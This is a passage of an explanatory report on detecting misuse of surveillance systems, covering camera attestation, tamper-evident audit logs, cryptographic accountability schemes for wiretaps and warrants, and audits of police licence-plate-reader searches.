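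Both signs are realistic ones to look for, and Antoniuk reports that the hacked Dahua devices in Ukraine showed them. In late 2022, members of Team OneFist, a pro-Ukrainian hacking group, turned and zoomed a camera mounted on a tower block in occupied Sevastopol to watch Russian helicopters and ships, 吳 reports. An alert for unexpected camera movement might have warned the owner.

The GRU warning is the most useful recent official guidance on detection. It tells owners to check that the accounts on each camera match the people who should have them, to review every remote login, and to turn on the camera's own logging "if available". The Dutch and Lithuanian documents are mostly about keeping intruders out, but one piece of Dutch advice also helps with detection. If staff use the administrator's account only for maintenance, as AIVD and MIVD recommend, an administrator login on a day without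 maintenance is suspicious in itself.

Comparing a camera's current settings with an earlier record can miss an intruder who has guessed the password and likes the existing view, because that intruder has no reason to change anything. The comparison also depends on the camera reporting its settings and accounts accurately. The altered telephone switches in Athens showed technicians a false list of running programs, and a camera with altered firmware could likewise leave an account off its list.

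### Making a camera prove what it is running

Remote attestation checks a device's software without relying on what that software reports about itself. It uses a security chip that holds a secret key and has a few memory registers that programs cannot set to a chosen value.

When the camera starts, a small piece of code that nobody can change runs first. It calculates a fingerprint of the next program, the same kind of short summary that reveals an altered model file, and gives it to the chip before starting that program. The next program does the same for the one after it. Each time, the chip combines the new fingerprint with the value already in the register:

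new value = fingerprint of (old value followed by the next program's fingerprint)

The final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order. If an intruder has altered any of them, the value will be different, and a program that starts later can't restore the original value.

The operator's server then sends the camera a random number. The chip signs the register value together with that number and returns the result, called a quote. The server checks the signature and compares the value with the one the approved firmware should produce. Because the number is new each time, an intruder can't record a valid quote and send it again later. *Peacock* (2026) describes how the server verifies that a quote came from a genuine chip. The manufacturer certifies a permanent key inside the chip. That key can't sign quotes, so the chip creates a second key that can, and the server verifies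 that both keys belong to the same chip.

*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes two techniques related to attestation. With secure boot, the camera checks each program's authenticity and refuses to start any that fails. With measured boot, the camera records the programs' fingerprints as it starts up. Both happen inside the device, whereas attestation lets someone outside see the result. Attestation also makes reproducible builds more useful, because the operator can compare the fingerprint of the software the camera is running with one that independent parties have calculated from the source code.

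A device that gives a correct quote may still be reporting to someone else. If the chip measures programs only at start-up, an intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program may leave the measured files unchanged. Adding an account or guessing a password doesn't alter any program, so the farmer's camera could have passed the test while strangers watched through it. Juniper's firewalls would also have passed, because the approved software had itself been altered. Many cheap or old cameras have no suitable chip, so their owners would have to replace them to use this test.

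### What these checks miss

The supplier's cloud is the largest gap in detection for many owners. A cloud camera sends video to the supplier all day, so the supplier's address has to be on the permitted list. Someone watching through a stolen support account gets the video from the supplier's servers, which adds no traffic to the owner's network. When hackers used Verkada's support account, even Cloudflare, a security company, learned about it from a reporter.

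Dahua's remote-access feature creates a similar problem, because an intruder can reach the camera through the same company server that the owner's phone uses. The GRU warning recommends switching off such peer-to-peer features. If the customer needs the cloud service, they can ask for a record of every login by the supplier's staff, though the supplier would keep that record itself. The list of permitted destinations should also name the supplier's specific service. Large hosting companies rent servers to anyone, so allowing all of a host's addresses may let the camera send data to an intruder's server there.

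Monitoring network traffic alone also can't show whether a camera's pictures are real. *Observability, Not Placement* (2026), a simulation study of smart-city networks, points out that this kind of monitoring misses false or replayed sensor data if the traffic keeps its usual pattern. An intruder who controls a camera could send yesterday's footage of an empty street at the usual rate. Staff can test for this by doing something unpredictable in front of the camera, such as holding up a card with a random number on it, and checking that it appears on the screen.

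The monitoring server is an attractive target because it holds a map of every device and controls which alarms people see. Kern and colleagues had to assume that theirs had not been compromised. An intruder who takes over a real one can delete an alert or add an address to the permitted list. The operator can reduce this risk by sending a one-way copy of the network traffic to a second machine, run by different administrators, that raises an alarm if the monitoring server stops reporting. The operator can also use attestation on the monitoring server, but it won't detect an administrator who misuses a legitimate login.

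None of these checks can detect an authorised user who misuses their access to view footage. When an officer opens a camera feed on a stalker's behalf, the camera still runs approved software with unchanged settings and sends the same video to the same recorder. The only trace may be an audit log entry showing the officer's name, the time and the search.

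## How can access be recorded so that nobody can quietly change the record?

An entry in the audit log may be the only trace of an officer's misuse, but whoever runs the system usually controls the log too. An administrator who wants to protect the officer can delete the entry. An intruder with an administrator's rights can do the same or stop the logging altogether, as the intruders in Athens did. Backups help only if these people cannot reach them.

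Cryptography can let any outsider who kept a few bytes of data from before a log was changed detect the change, although it cannot stop someone who controls the computer from making it. Engineers call such a log tamper-evident.

### Hashes and chains

The fingerprints that reveal an altered model file or camera program come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash whether the input is one word or a week of video. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. There are more possible inputs than hashes, so some inputs must share a hash, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two that do under SHA-256.

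The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. It works like the register in a camera's security chip. The system calculates each new hash from the previous hash and the new entry, so the latest hash depends on every entry. If an outsider has a copy of the latest hash and an administrator then alters an old entry, the outsider can recalculate the chain and find that the result doesn't match the copy.

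Checking one entry in a chain is inconvenient because an outsider has to recalculate everything after it. In a police log, that could mean showing the outsider half a million unrelated searches to prove that one search is there.

### A tree of eight searches

A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of logs designed for transparency, describes Merkle trees and blockchains as the usual basis for such logs. Suppose a log contains eight searches. The system hashes each search, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, the root, is left.

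| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single searches | H1, H2, H3, H4, **H5**, H6, H7, H8 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, **H78** |
| Groups of four | **H1234**, H5678 |
| Root | H12345678 |

To prove that search 6 is in the log, the operator gives an auditor the search itself and the three hashes in bold. The auditor already has the root and makes these calculations, where h is the hash function:

H6 = h(search 6)

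H56 = h(H5 followed by H6)

H5678 = h(H56 followed by H78)

root = h(H1234 followed by H5678)

If the result matches the root, the log contains exactly this search. The auditor has not had to read the other seven.

Suppose an administrator replaces the officer's name in search 6. This changes H6, which changes H56, H5678 and the root. The other 11 hashes stay the same. To keep the old root, the administrator would need to find different data with the same hash, which the hash function is designed to make infeasible.

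Doubling the number of searches in the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 searches has 20 levels below the root, so a proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Listing the hashes of all the searches would take about 33.6 million bytes.

### Proving that a log has only grown

The root also changes when officers make new searches, so an auditor who sees a different root today needs to know whether the operator has only added entries. Suppose yesterday's log had six searches and its root was h(H1234 followed by H56). Today it has eight, and the operator gives the auditor H1234, H56 and H78.

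The auditor combines H1234 and H56 and gets yesterday's root. Then they combine H56 with H78, join the result to H1234, and get today's root. Both roots are built from the same H1234 and H56, so nobody has changed the first six searches. If someone had deleted a search overnight, the operator could not find hashes that produce both roots. This "consistency proof" stays short in a large log for the same reason that the proof for a single entry does.

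An earlier root lets an auditor detect changes only to entries that were in the log when the auditor received that root. If the operator sends out a root once a day, an administrator has up to a day to rewrite the newest search records without leaving any sign.

### Why outsiders have to compare roots

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, a complete one for the police department and one for the auditor that omits embarrassing searches. Each log could pass every consistency proof. The department and the auditor would discover the deception only by comparing the root hashes of their logs.

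To make such comparisons routine, the operator can send every new root to several witnesses. These are independent organisations that check that each new root extends the last one they saw, then publish it. For a city's plate readers, the witnesses might be a court, a newspaper and a university in another state. They do not need to see any searches. One honest witness can be enough, provided the auditor compares roots with it. If the operator also signs each root, two different signed roots for a log of the same length prove that the operator has cheated.

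Logs of this kind are already widely used on the web. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for a website's identity so that browsers will trust it. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, public logs record the certificates these authorities issue, and a browser can report any unlogged certificate it encounters. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, points out that the logs only supply evidence. Anyone can read them, but in practice only browser makers can punish an authority, by refusing its certificates.

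Certificates are public documents, so publishing them harms nobody, whereas a police force has much more to keep secret. Browser makers also insist that certificates be logged, and nobody plays that role for the operators of surveillance systems.

### Recording events before an intruder can erase them

A log of searches also misses an administrator who copies the plate database directly. The operator can detect this by recording system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file. Programs on a busy computer make many of these calls, and logging software often holds the records in a queue before storing them. An intruder who takes over the computer quickly enough can remove the evidence of the break-in from the queue.

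*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a faster system built to close this gap without using a Merkle tree. As soon as an event occurs, Nitro uses a secret key to calculate a tag, a short code that nobody can produce without the key. It then overwrites the key with a new one. An intruder who gains full control a moment later finds only the new key and can't make valid tags for a rewritten account of the break-in. An auditor who knows the starting key can recalculate all the tags and find the alteration.

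Such protection can take a lot of processor time. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an earlier system called QuickLog2 used between 15.9% and 895.1% as much processor time as the programs it was recording. At the upper end, the computer spent about nine times as long on the log as on its real work. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on realistic tasks. Under the same conditions, the other systems lost between 31% and 98% of the entries, while Nitro lost almost none. The lost entries may matter more than the speed, because an intruder could overload a computer to make it lose evidence.

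Nitro protects only the entries logged before the intruder gained full control. After that, the intruder has the current key and can record anything. The auditor must also be trustworthy, because the auditor knows the starting key and could use it to forge the whole log. Nitro therefore suits an organisation's own investigators, but citizens would still need a published root that they can check without a secret.

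### How to publish a secret

Investigators have good reason to keep some records secret, because a suspect who learns of a wiretap will stop talking. Bates, Butler and colleagues found in *Accountable Wiretapping* that manuals and other product documents for American wiretap systems describe very little logging. This is partly deliberate, since a rogue technician could use a list of taps to warn the targets.

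Publishing a hash of each wiretap order would not keep the target secret. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer can hash them all and look for a match. Even in the proof above, an auditor who guessed the contents of search 5 could use the hash H5 to confirm the guess.

A cryptographic commitment avoids this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing it. Nobody can guess the number, so the commitment reveals nothing about the order. When the order no longer needs to be secret, the court publishes it with the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the original commitment. The court cannot substitute a different order, because its hash would not match.

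### Counting the wiretaps

In 2012, Bates and colleagues proposed adding a device, the Encryptor, to a phone company's wiretap equipment. The Encryptor receives a copy of what the equipment sends to the police, encrypts and signs it, and passes it to an outside storage service. The court that authorises the taps issues the keys. The storage service cannot read the records or tell which ones belong to the same tap. The scheme publishes only the statistics that the authorities choose to release.

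A court auditor can decrypt the records of a particular tap and check whether it ran past the dates in the order. The Encryptor numbers the records, so a missing one leaves a gap in the numbering. It also sends dummy records at random times, which help the auditor notice if the storage service has cut off the end of the file. If a tap has one dummy record a minute on average, the chance of five minutes passing without any is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so five minutes without records at the end would be suspicious.

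Another official, called an accountant in the design, sees only how many taps started and ended. The Encryptor attaches encrypted counters to the records, and the storage service uses homomorphic encryption to add them up without decrypting them. If the courts approved 40 taps in March but the total is 41, somebody has probably started a tap without an order. The accountant can find the day in five steps by asking for the total for half the month, then for half of the suspicious half, and so on.

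The stored copy can also reveal an attempt to keep call records from reaching the police. A suspect who starts and abandons more than about six calls a second can overload the channel that carries call details to investigators. If the police are missing records that the storage service has, the auditor can see when the records were lost and fill the gaps.

Bates and colleagues tested the system on phone records from a large university and estimated that three ordinary PCs could log every American wiretap. It covered only taps that record the numbers of incoming and outgoing calls, but these made up 98% of American wiretap orders in 2008.

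The scheme relies on the phone company to send every tap through the Encryptor. It can catch an employee who misuses the normal wiretap function, but not one who copies calls elsewhere in the network. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would not prevent an attack like the one in Athens. A phone company and a police force could also conspire to bypass the device. The accountant and the court have to be honest too, since either could give a false report.

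### Matching a request to a court order

A system called AUDIT lets the public do some of the checking. Frankle, Park and colleagues designed it for court orders that require technology companies to hand over customers' data (*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, 2018). American judges often seal these orders temporarily and then forget about them, so they stay secret indefinitely. People can also forge orders. In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

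In AUDIT, the courts, agencies and companies post to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

| Who posts | What they post | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order and the date its seal expires | That an order exists and when to ask for it |
| Law enforcement agency | A commitment to its request and a proof that it matches an order | Whether the agency asked for what a judge allowed |
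| Company | A commitment to the data it supplied and a proof that they fit the order | Whether the company supplied only what the order covered |
| Courts jointly | Totals, such as the number of orders by type of crime | How much surveillance the courts are authorising |

The proofs in the table are zero-knowledge proofs, which let a reader confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. An agency can use one to show that the email address in its hidden request matches the one in a judge's hidden order. If identifying the order would reveal too much, the agency can show that the request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without disclosing which. A proof takes up 287 bytes, and an agency needs at most a couple of minutes to create one, which a reader can check in about a third of a second. A prosecutor who forged an order could not produce a valid proof, because no judge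 would have posted a matching commitment.

The courts can also calculate the totals without revealing how many orders each judge issued. In AUDIT, each judge splits their number into random shares that add up to it, and sends one share to each of the twelve regional federal appeals courts. With only three recipients, for example, a judge could split 7 into 52, −80 and 35. Each appeals court adds up the shares it receives from all the judges, and the twelve sums together give the national total. The appeals courts could work out an individual judge's number only if all twelve conspired. In a test with 1,000 simulated judges, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds.

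If an agency sends a company a request that differs from the one it posted, the company can report it to the judge. The agency can likewise report a company that posts false information. But if the two conspire, they can post nothing, or post false entries that agree with each other. Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to catch this by checking the ledger when prosecutors present the data as evidence. That works only if the case goes to court, and a foreign spy or an official watching a political rival does not plan to prosecute.

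AUDIT also assumes that the courts follow the rules. To set up the proof system, its designers have to generate certain random numbers and then destroy them, because anyone who knew them could "prove" false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions do this together, so that the setup is secure as long as one of them is honest.

### Checking the auditor

A zero-knowledge proof can be used to compare two documents, but not to decide whether a search was necessary and proportionate. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) leaves that decision to a human auditor. Its system, VAMS, is meant to ensure that the auditor receives accurate records and reports them honestly. One intended use was auditing British police access to phone records. Police at the time requested the records without outside approval, and the Investigatory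 Powers Commissioner's Office reviewed the requests afterwards.

In VAMS, an agency adds its request to a log, and the phone company answers only requests it finds there. The auditor checks the log for misuse and publishes statistics. People can find requests about themselves but not about others. In a wiretap case, the system would presumably have to delay showing suspects these requests, or they would learn that the police were listening.

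A person may also want proof that nobody has made a request about them. An ordinary Merkle tree cannot easily provide this, because the operator would have to show the whole log. One of the two VAMS prototypes uses Trillian, open-source software that adds a second tree with a fixed place for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Nearly all the places are empty, and identical empty branches have the same hash, so the software has to calculate hashes only for the few branches in use. The operator can then prove that nothing is recorded under a particular key.

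For the statistics, Hicks and colleagues adapted a voting method called ThreeBallot. Each voter gets three ballot papers and votes for a candidate by marking that name on two of them, or against by marking it on one. If 100 voters leave 160 marks beside a name, the candidate has 60 votes. Everyone can count the published ballots, but nobody can tell from a single ballot how anyone voted. VAMS splits up the details of requests in a similar way, so outsiders can check the auditor's figures without seeing the requests.

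The public can therefore catch an auditor who publishes false numbers, and people who compare roots can catch a server that shows them different logs. Neither check exposes an agency and a phone company that agree to exchange data without logging the exchange.

### Access that leaves no entry

All three designs have the same weakness. A tamper-evident log can prove that someone made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true or that nobody obtained the data another way, such as directly from an exposed camera. Frankle and colleagues accept that no technology can by itself force a log to match real events.

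Operators can narrow this gap by encrypting the data so that it can be decrypted only after the access is logged. Kaptchuk, in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, describes the aim as a master key that is mathematically unusable until the audit trail exists. An ordinary master key works for anyone who steals it, and using it need not leave a trace.

### Making the log entry part of the key

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) describes how this could apply to end-to-end encrypted messages. A law enforcement agency asks a judge for a warrant, then activates it by posting to a public ledger. The post includes any facts about the warrant that the rules make public, and a proof that the warrant obeys limits set in advance, such as a maximum number of targets. Only then can the agency decrypt the users' messages covered by the warrant.

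Existing cryptography is sufficient for messages sent after activation. The agency's post contains the encrypted warrant. Before sending a message, a user's phone fetches the latest post and encrypts the message twice, once for the recipient and once for the agency. The agency can open its copy only if the warrant covers that message, and otherwise learns nothing from the message. The post does not reveal the target to the phone.

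Police often want older messages too, for instance after a terrorist attack. Giving them access to these is much harder, because the phone has to encrypt each message before anyone knows whether there will be a warrant. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer's solution uses "extractable witness encryption", in which the proof that the warrant is on the ledger serves as the key. But they note that a general form of such encryption is unlikely to exist. They also prove that any scheme meeting their definition for old messages would imply that a version of it exists, so a different design cannot avoid the problem entirely.

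A corrupt judge and a corrupt agency could still approve and use an unjustified warrant, but unlike the conspirators in AUDIT, they would have to post to the ledger and stay within the preset limits. How much the public learned would depend on the rules. For example, a published count of warrants would expose mass surveillance but perhaps not a single warrant against a journalist. The ledger also has to be secure, because conspirators who controlled it could create an entry that nobody else saw. Green and colleagues add that determined criminals could avoid the system by encrypting their messages separately first.

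*Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, by Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues, describes a system that avoids the problem with old messages by trusting a committee. Each user has a secret that can unmask them for a limited period, such as a month. The service's operator holds part of the secret. The rest is encrypted, and the members of a changing, anonymous committee each hold a share of the decryption key. They decrypt it only if the agency proves it has a judge's warrant and leaves a record on the ledger. In the paper's example, the agency learns who sent an anonymous message but not what it said.

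The operator and the agency cannot unmask anyone by themselves, and neither can a majority of the committee. But an operator who conspired with enough committee members would have both parts of the secret. The scheme also assumes an honest judge and an honest auditor, who can read every warrant. If someone stole the judge's signing key and signed warrants with it, the court could notice that the ledger held more warrants than it had signed.

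Agencies can also monitor each other's searches by sharing control of the decryption. In one FBI investigation of bank robberies, agents obtained lists of about 150,000 phones that had been near three banks and found one phone that was present at all the robberies. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) shows how several agencies could find such a phone without seeing the other numbers. The lists stay encrypted under all the agencies' keys, and the agencies decrypt only the numbers that appear on every list. Any agency can keep its own record of the search, or stop an overly broad one by deleting its temporary key, so all the agencies would have to conspire to search in secret. A test on 150,000 encrypted numbers took 10.5 minutes.

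### Could this work for cameras?

A city could apply the same principle to licence-plate readers without the more exotic cryptography. Each camera would encrypt its sightings, and an organisation independent of the police would hold the keys. The organisation would release a key only after receiving proof that the search was in the log and that witnesses had received the root. A thief with a stolen password, an officer selling searches or a supplier's support technician would then have to leave an entry in the log before seeing anything.

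Under this arrangement, police could not search during an emergency if the key holder was offline. The encryption would also hinder AI search, as it would with customer-held keys.

This system would not protect the pictures before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. An intruder who had hacked into the camera could still watch the live image, and an officer could look up a car through the proper procedure and pass the result to a friend. The key holder could also conspire with the police, although the city could make this harder by dividing the key among several organisations.

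### Is anyone using these schemes?

Certificate Transparency shows that tamper-evident logs can work on a large scale, but the schemes for secret surveillance come from research papers. Bates and colleagues built a proof of concept, Frankle and colleagues ran theirs on randomly generated data, and VAMS exists as two prototypes. Green and colleagues say they are not proposing their system for real-world use. Fetzer and colleagues say theirs is not practically efficient because its encrypted messages are too large.

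AUDIT had the most definite plans for a trial. In August 2018 MIT News reported that its designers were exploring a partnership with individual federal judges to develop a working prototype. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, hoped that court administrators would take up AUDIT, which was inspired by his proposal for public cover sheets on sealed orders. The report describes an early discussion and is not evidence that any court adopted the system.

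## Can misuse be found by searching the records of use?

Even a log that nobody can secretly change reveals misuse only if someone checks it. In April 2026 Flock announced a tool for checking records of plate searches. In a release carried by Police Magazine, it described the process until then as "manual, tedious, and reactive", meaning that investigators tended to open the log after somebody had complained. Flock also said in the release that it had always kept a record of every search. This is hard to reconcile with Mountain View's account that Flock had no records of the outside searches of the city's camera in 2024.

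### Officers who followed people they knew

In July 2024 the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta, texted his ex-girlfriend that he had looked her up with a "Flock camera". He promised never to do it again. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that she learned the extent of his searches from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs obtained through public-records requests. He had searched for her plate and her teenage daughter's about 600 times. The searches for her car, often made between midnight and 4 a.m., covered about 13 months and stopped in August 2025, so he apparently made most of them after his promise. State agents arrested him that November, and he died before trial.

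Lookout (2025) reports that he had also searched data from cameras in Capitola, California, and that Capitola's police chief said she had not known. If these searches were nationwide, they were recorded in many other agencies' logs, but they would not have stood out among thousands of searches by people outside those agencies.

Colleagues and journalists exposed other cases. An officer in Orange City, Florida, searched for his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times in 2024, her mother's at least 24 times and her father's at least 15. Another officer noticed because he did it so often, according to 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, the sheriff's office fired a deputy after a reporter's inquiry. It determined that he had used automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs) to search for his former fiancée's plate thousands of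 times over several years, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* reports that the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, resigned after allegedly making more than 200 searches in several months to follow an ex-girlfriend and her new partner.

The largest search totals are still allegations. *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* (Morales, 2026) reports that Kentucky authorities arrested a Shively officer over more than 2,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faces 100 felony counts after allegedly searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

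By August 2026 The Washington Post had counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 of the cases the target was a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman the officer wanted to meet. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock, which has about 140,000 active users, so the count includes roughly one user in 3,000. An investor in the company called the number "infinitesimally small".

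But the newspaper's count includes only people who were caught, and such counts rise when departments start looking. The Institute for Justice's database had more than 100 incidents in mid-August and 197 by early September. Its totals are not comparable with the newspaper's because it covers mistaken stops as well as deliberate misuse. Still, several of the newer entries came from audits that departments had just done.

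The known cases are also skewed toward officers who revealed their surveillance, because an officer who followed someone and kept quiet about it would have been much harder to catch. Several of the men told the women what they had seen. The Orange City officer called his girlfriend to show her videos of her own driving, and a police lieutenant in Kansas texted his ex-wife about where she had taken the children. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, told The Washington Post that an abuser wants to seem omniscient.

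### What a search for words turns up

Outsiders can also search the logs for particular words. EFF studied ten months of nationwide Flock searches and found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of searches in connection with protests. EFF later added that Delaware's state police had queried the network nine times in March 2025 about an animal-rights group's actions, and that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyping language about Romani people in searches, often without mentioning a crime. After studying millions of searches, EFF concluded that police had moved beyond specific investigations and now used the network for "virtually any whim".

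Police can use the same logs to look for searches of a particular kind. An audit in Columbus, Ohio, identified more than 15,000 searches apparently related to immigration among almost 20 million, according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026).

This kind of analysis can show a pattern across dozens of departments that no single department would see, but it can't establish whether a particular search broke the rules. An officer who types "protest" may be looking for someone who assaulted a bystander at a protest, and if department policy allows police to monitor demonstrations, a search made to monitor one is not capture either. The figures are also minimums, because a keyword search of the records finds only the officers who wrote down what they were doing.

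The Next Web reports that Have I Been Flocked asked more than 6,500 agencies for their audit logs, and that its organisers warn the collection is incomplete and often redacted. Have I Been Flocked also says that Flock has since removed plate numbers and free-text reasons from the logs, so agencies can no longer see which plates outsiders looked up in their data. If so, a woman could no longer learn from another city's log that a police chief in Georgia had been searching for her car.

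### Why "investigation" is hard to check

A reviewer normally starts with the stated reason for a search. If the officer has entered a case number, the reviewer can check that the case exists, that this officer was working on it and that the car has some connection to it. Software can do much of this for every search. If the reason is just "investigation", the reviewer has nothing to look up and has to ask the officer, who has a motive to lie if the search was improper.

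Such entries are very common. The Institute for Justice, which is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its plate readers, found that three reasons ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that 85% of searches had a one-word justification and that less than 3% were linked to a criminal case. Both organisations campaign against the cameras, but they took the figures from police records.

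Soon after Flock introduced its word filter in June 2025, officers found that it accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe", according to the ACLU (2026). The company then replaced the text box with a menu, which gave dishonest users a list of acceptable answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Flock did not let agencies require a case number until July 2025.

A menu of search reasons would probably not have stopped an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, who, according to the criminal complaint, admitted searching for a woman's car and labelling the searches as "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office. Compulsory case numbers would help more, but officers often search for a plate before anyone knows whose it is, so a car's absence from the case file justifies a question but doesn't prove misuse.

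### Reading a random sample

A supervisor with limited time might read a few hundred searches chosen at random. Suppose one search in 1,000 is improper. The chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

So the supervisor has a 26% chance of finding any misuse, and would have to read about 3,000 searches to raise that to 95%. This assumes the supervisor recognises every improper search. If half of them go unnoticed because the officer typed something plausible, the supervisor would have to read about 6,000.

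Atlanta's police reviewed all 115,578 searches they had made so far in 2026 and flagged 79 of them, or 0.07% (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). Even if all 79 were improper, a random sample of 300 searches would have had only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The city stresses that a flag does not mean an officer broke a rule. In September the police chief expected an answer within 60 days, and on 18 November *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (95.5 WSB, 2026) still gave the timeline as 60 days.

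The department reported that 99.93% of searches complied with policy. Neither report explains how compliance was established for the other 115,499 searches. If the reviewers had only an officer's stated reason, they could say at most that nothing looked wrong.

Random samples are more useful for measuring misuse than for catching it. If a careful reviewer checks 3,000 randomly chosen searches against their cases and finds nothing improper, the department can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A better way to catch a stalker is to list the plates each officer searches most often, because somebody who follows an ex-partner searches for the same plate over and over. The Braselton chief's ex-girlfriend's plate would have been near the top of his list.

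### What the automated tools look for

Flock's Audit Assistance scans officers' searches for suspicious activity, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by officers who are off duty, and notifies supervisors in the app. Flock has not explained in detail how the tool works, according to WorldPing's *Flock says its new tool will help identify police abuse*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. About a quarter of agencies had switched the tool on when The Washington Post published its investigation in early August. WKBW reported soon afterwards that around a third had.

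The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with exposing three deputies accused of tracking people they had relationships with (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*). Flock says that police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct. But a Georgia sheriff criticized Flock after an audit ended with deputies fired, saying it had "failed from the beginning" because its products should have included safeguards (CBS News, *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*).

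In other places, the tools have flagged only searches that appear legitimate. In McDonough, Georgia, Flock's system flagged 32 searches between January and July 2026, and the police department judged all 32 proper, WSB-TV reports. Police in Kalamazoo, Michigan, reviewed every search flagged in October and reached the same conclusion, according to Public Media Network's *KDPS Reports on October License Plate Reader Audit to Citizens Review Board* (2026). The flags may all have been false alarms, but both departments were judging their own officers, so a reviewer may have accepted a bad explanation.

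An agency's audit also covers only its own users. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits and software that looks for anomalies, but neither covers the thousands of outside agencies that can search the town's cameras, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026). Bluffton has to rely on each of those agencies to watch its own staff.

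### A thousand bad searches in a million

As with network monitoring, most flags will be false alarms when misuse is rare. If 1,000 out of a million searches are improper, a detector that flags 90% of the improper searches and 1% of the rest will produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct.

At five minutes per flag, one reviewer would need about 23 working weeks to check all the flags in the example. If every flag also caused one of Flock's planned lockouts, the system would interrupt officers doing legitimate work 9,990 times, sometimes during an emergency.

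The share of correct flags depends mainly on the false-alarm rate:

| Proper searches wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 900 | 90% |

The table overstates how well detection works, because it keeps the number of correct flags at 900 throughout. A detector that raises fewer false alarms usually also misses more misuse.

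A department can catch a person making improper searches without catching every search. If a detector had an independent 10% chance of flagging each improper search, it would still be likely to catch frequent offenders. A Milwaukee officer secretly searched for a romantic partner's location 124 times, according to court documents cited by WKBW, and would be practically certain to be flagged at least once. The Menasha officer, whom prosecutors accuse of five unauthorised searches, according to The Marshall Project (2026), would have a 41% chance of being flagged. Someone who made a single improper search would have a 10% chance.

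A tool's chances of catching each improper search are not independent. If it misses the first search because the officer was on duty and gave an ordinary reason, it will probably miss the next four for the same reason. Repeated searches also produce false alarms, since a detective who spends three months on one burglary crew will search for the same few cars repeatedly.

### Records that nobody should open

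A decoy record avoids most of these false alarms. It is a false entry that no legitimate user has a reason to open, such as an invented number plate with a few weeks of invented sightings. Opening it triggers an alarm, and the operator doesn't have to decide whether the user's behaviour was unusual.

Suppose an operator hides 300 decoys in a database and an intruder opens a random 1% of all the records. Each decoy has a 99% chance of being left alone, so the chance that the intruder meets at least one is:

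1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The size of the database makes almost no difference, because the intruder opens a fixed share of it. An intruder who opens 0.1% of the records has only a 26% chance of opening a decoy. Someone who looks up one real person almost never opens one. Decoys are therefore good at catching people who browse or copy in bulk, but nearly useless against an officer looking up an ex-wife. They would also miss a foreign service that searched the FBI's list of monitored phone numbers for a single agent's number, although a service that copied the entire list would copy every decoy with it.

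A decoy plate number has to look real but must not belong to a car on the road, or police may stop an innocent driver. As few people as possible should know which records are false. Even administrators should not be told unless necessary, because theirs are the accounts an intruder would most like to steal. Backup software reads every record, so it has to be exempt from the alert that reading a decoy sets off, and an intruder could avoid the alert by copying the backup instead.

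When an officer asks for "a white van near the station", AI search compares the description with every stored object, so a decoy may appear in the results through no fault of the officer. The alarm should probably sound only when someone opens the decoy's full record or exports it.

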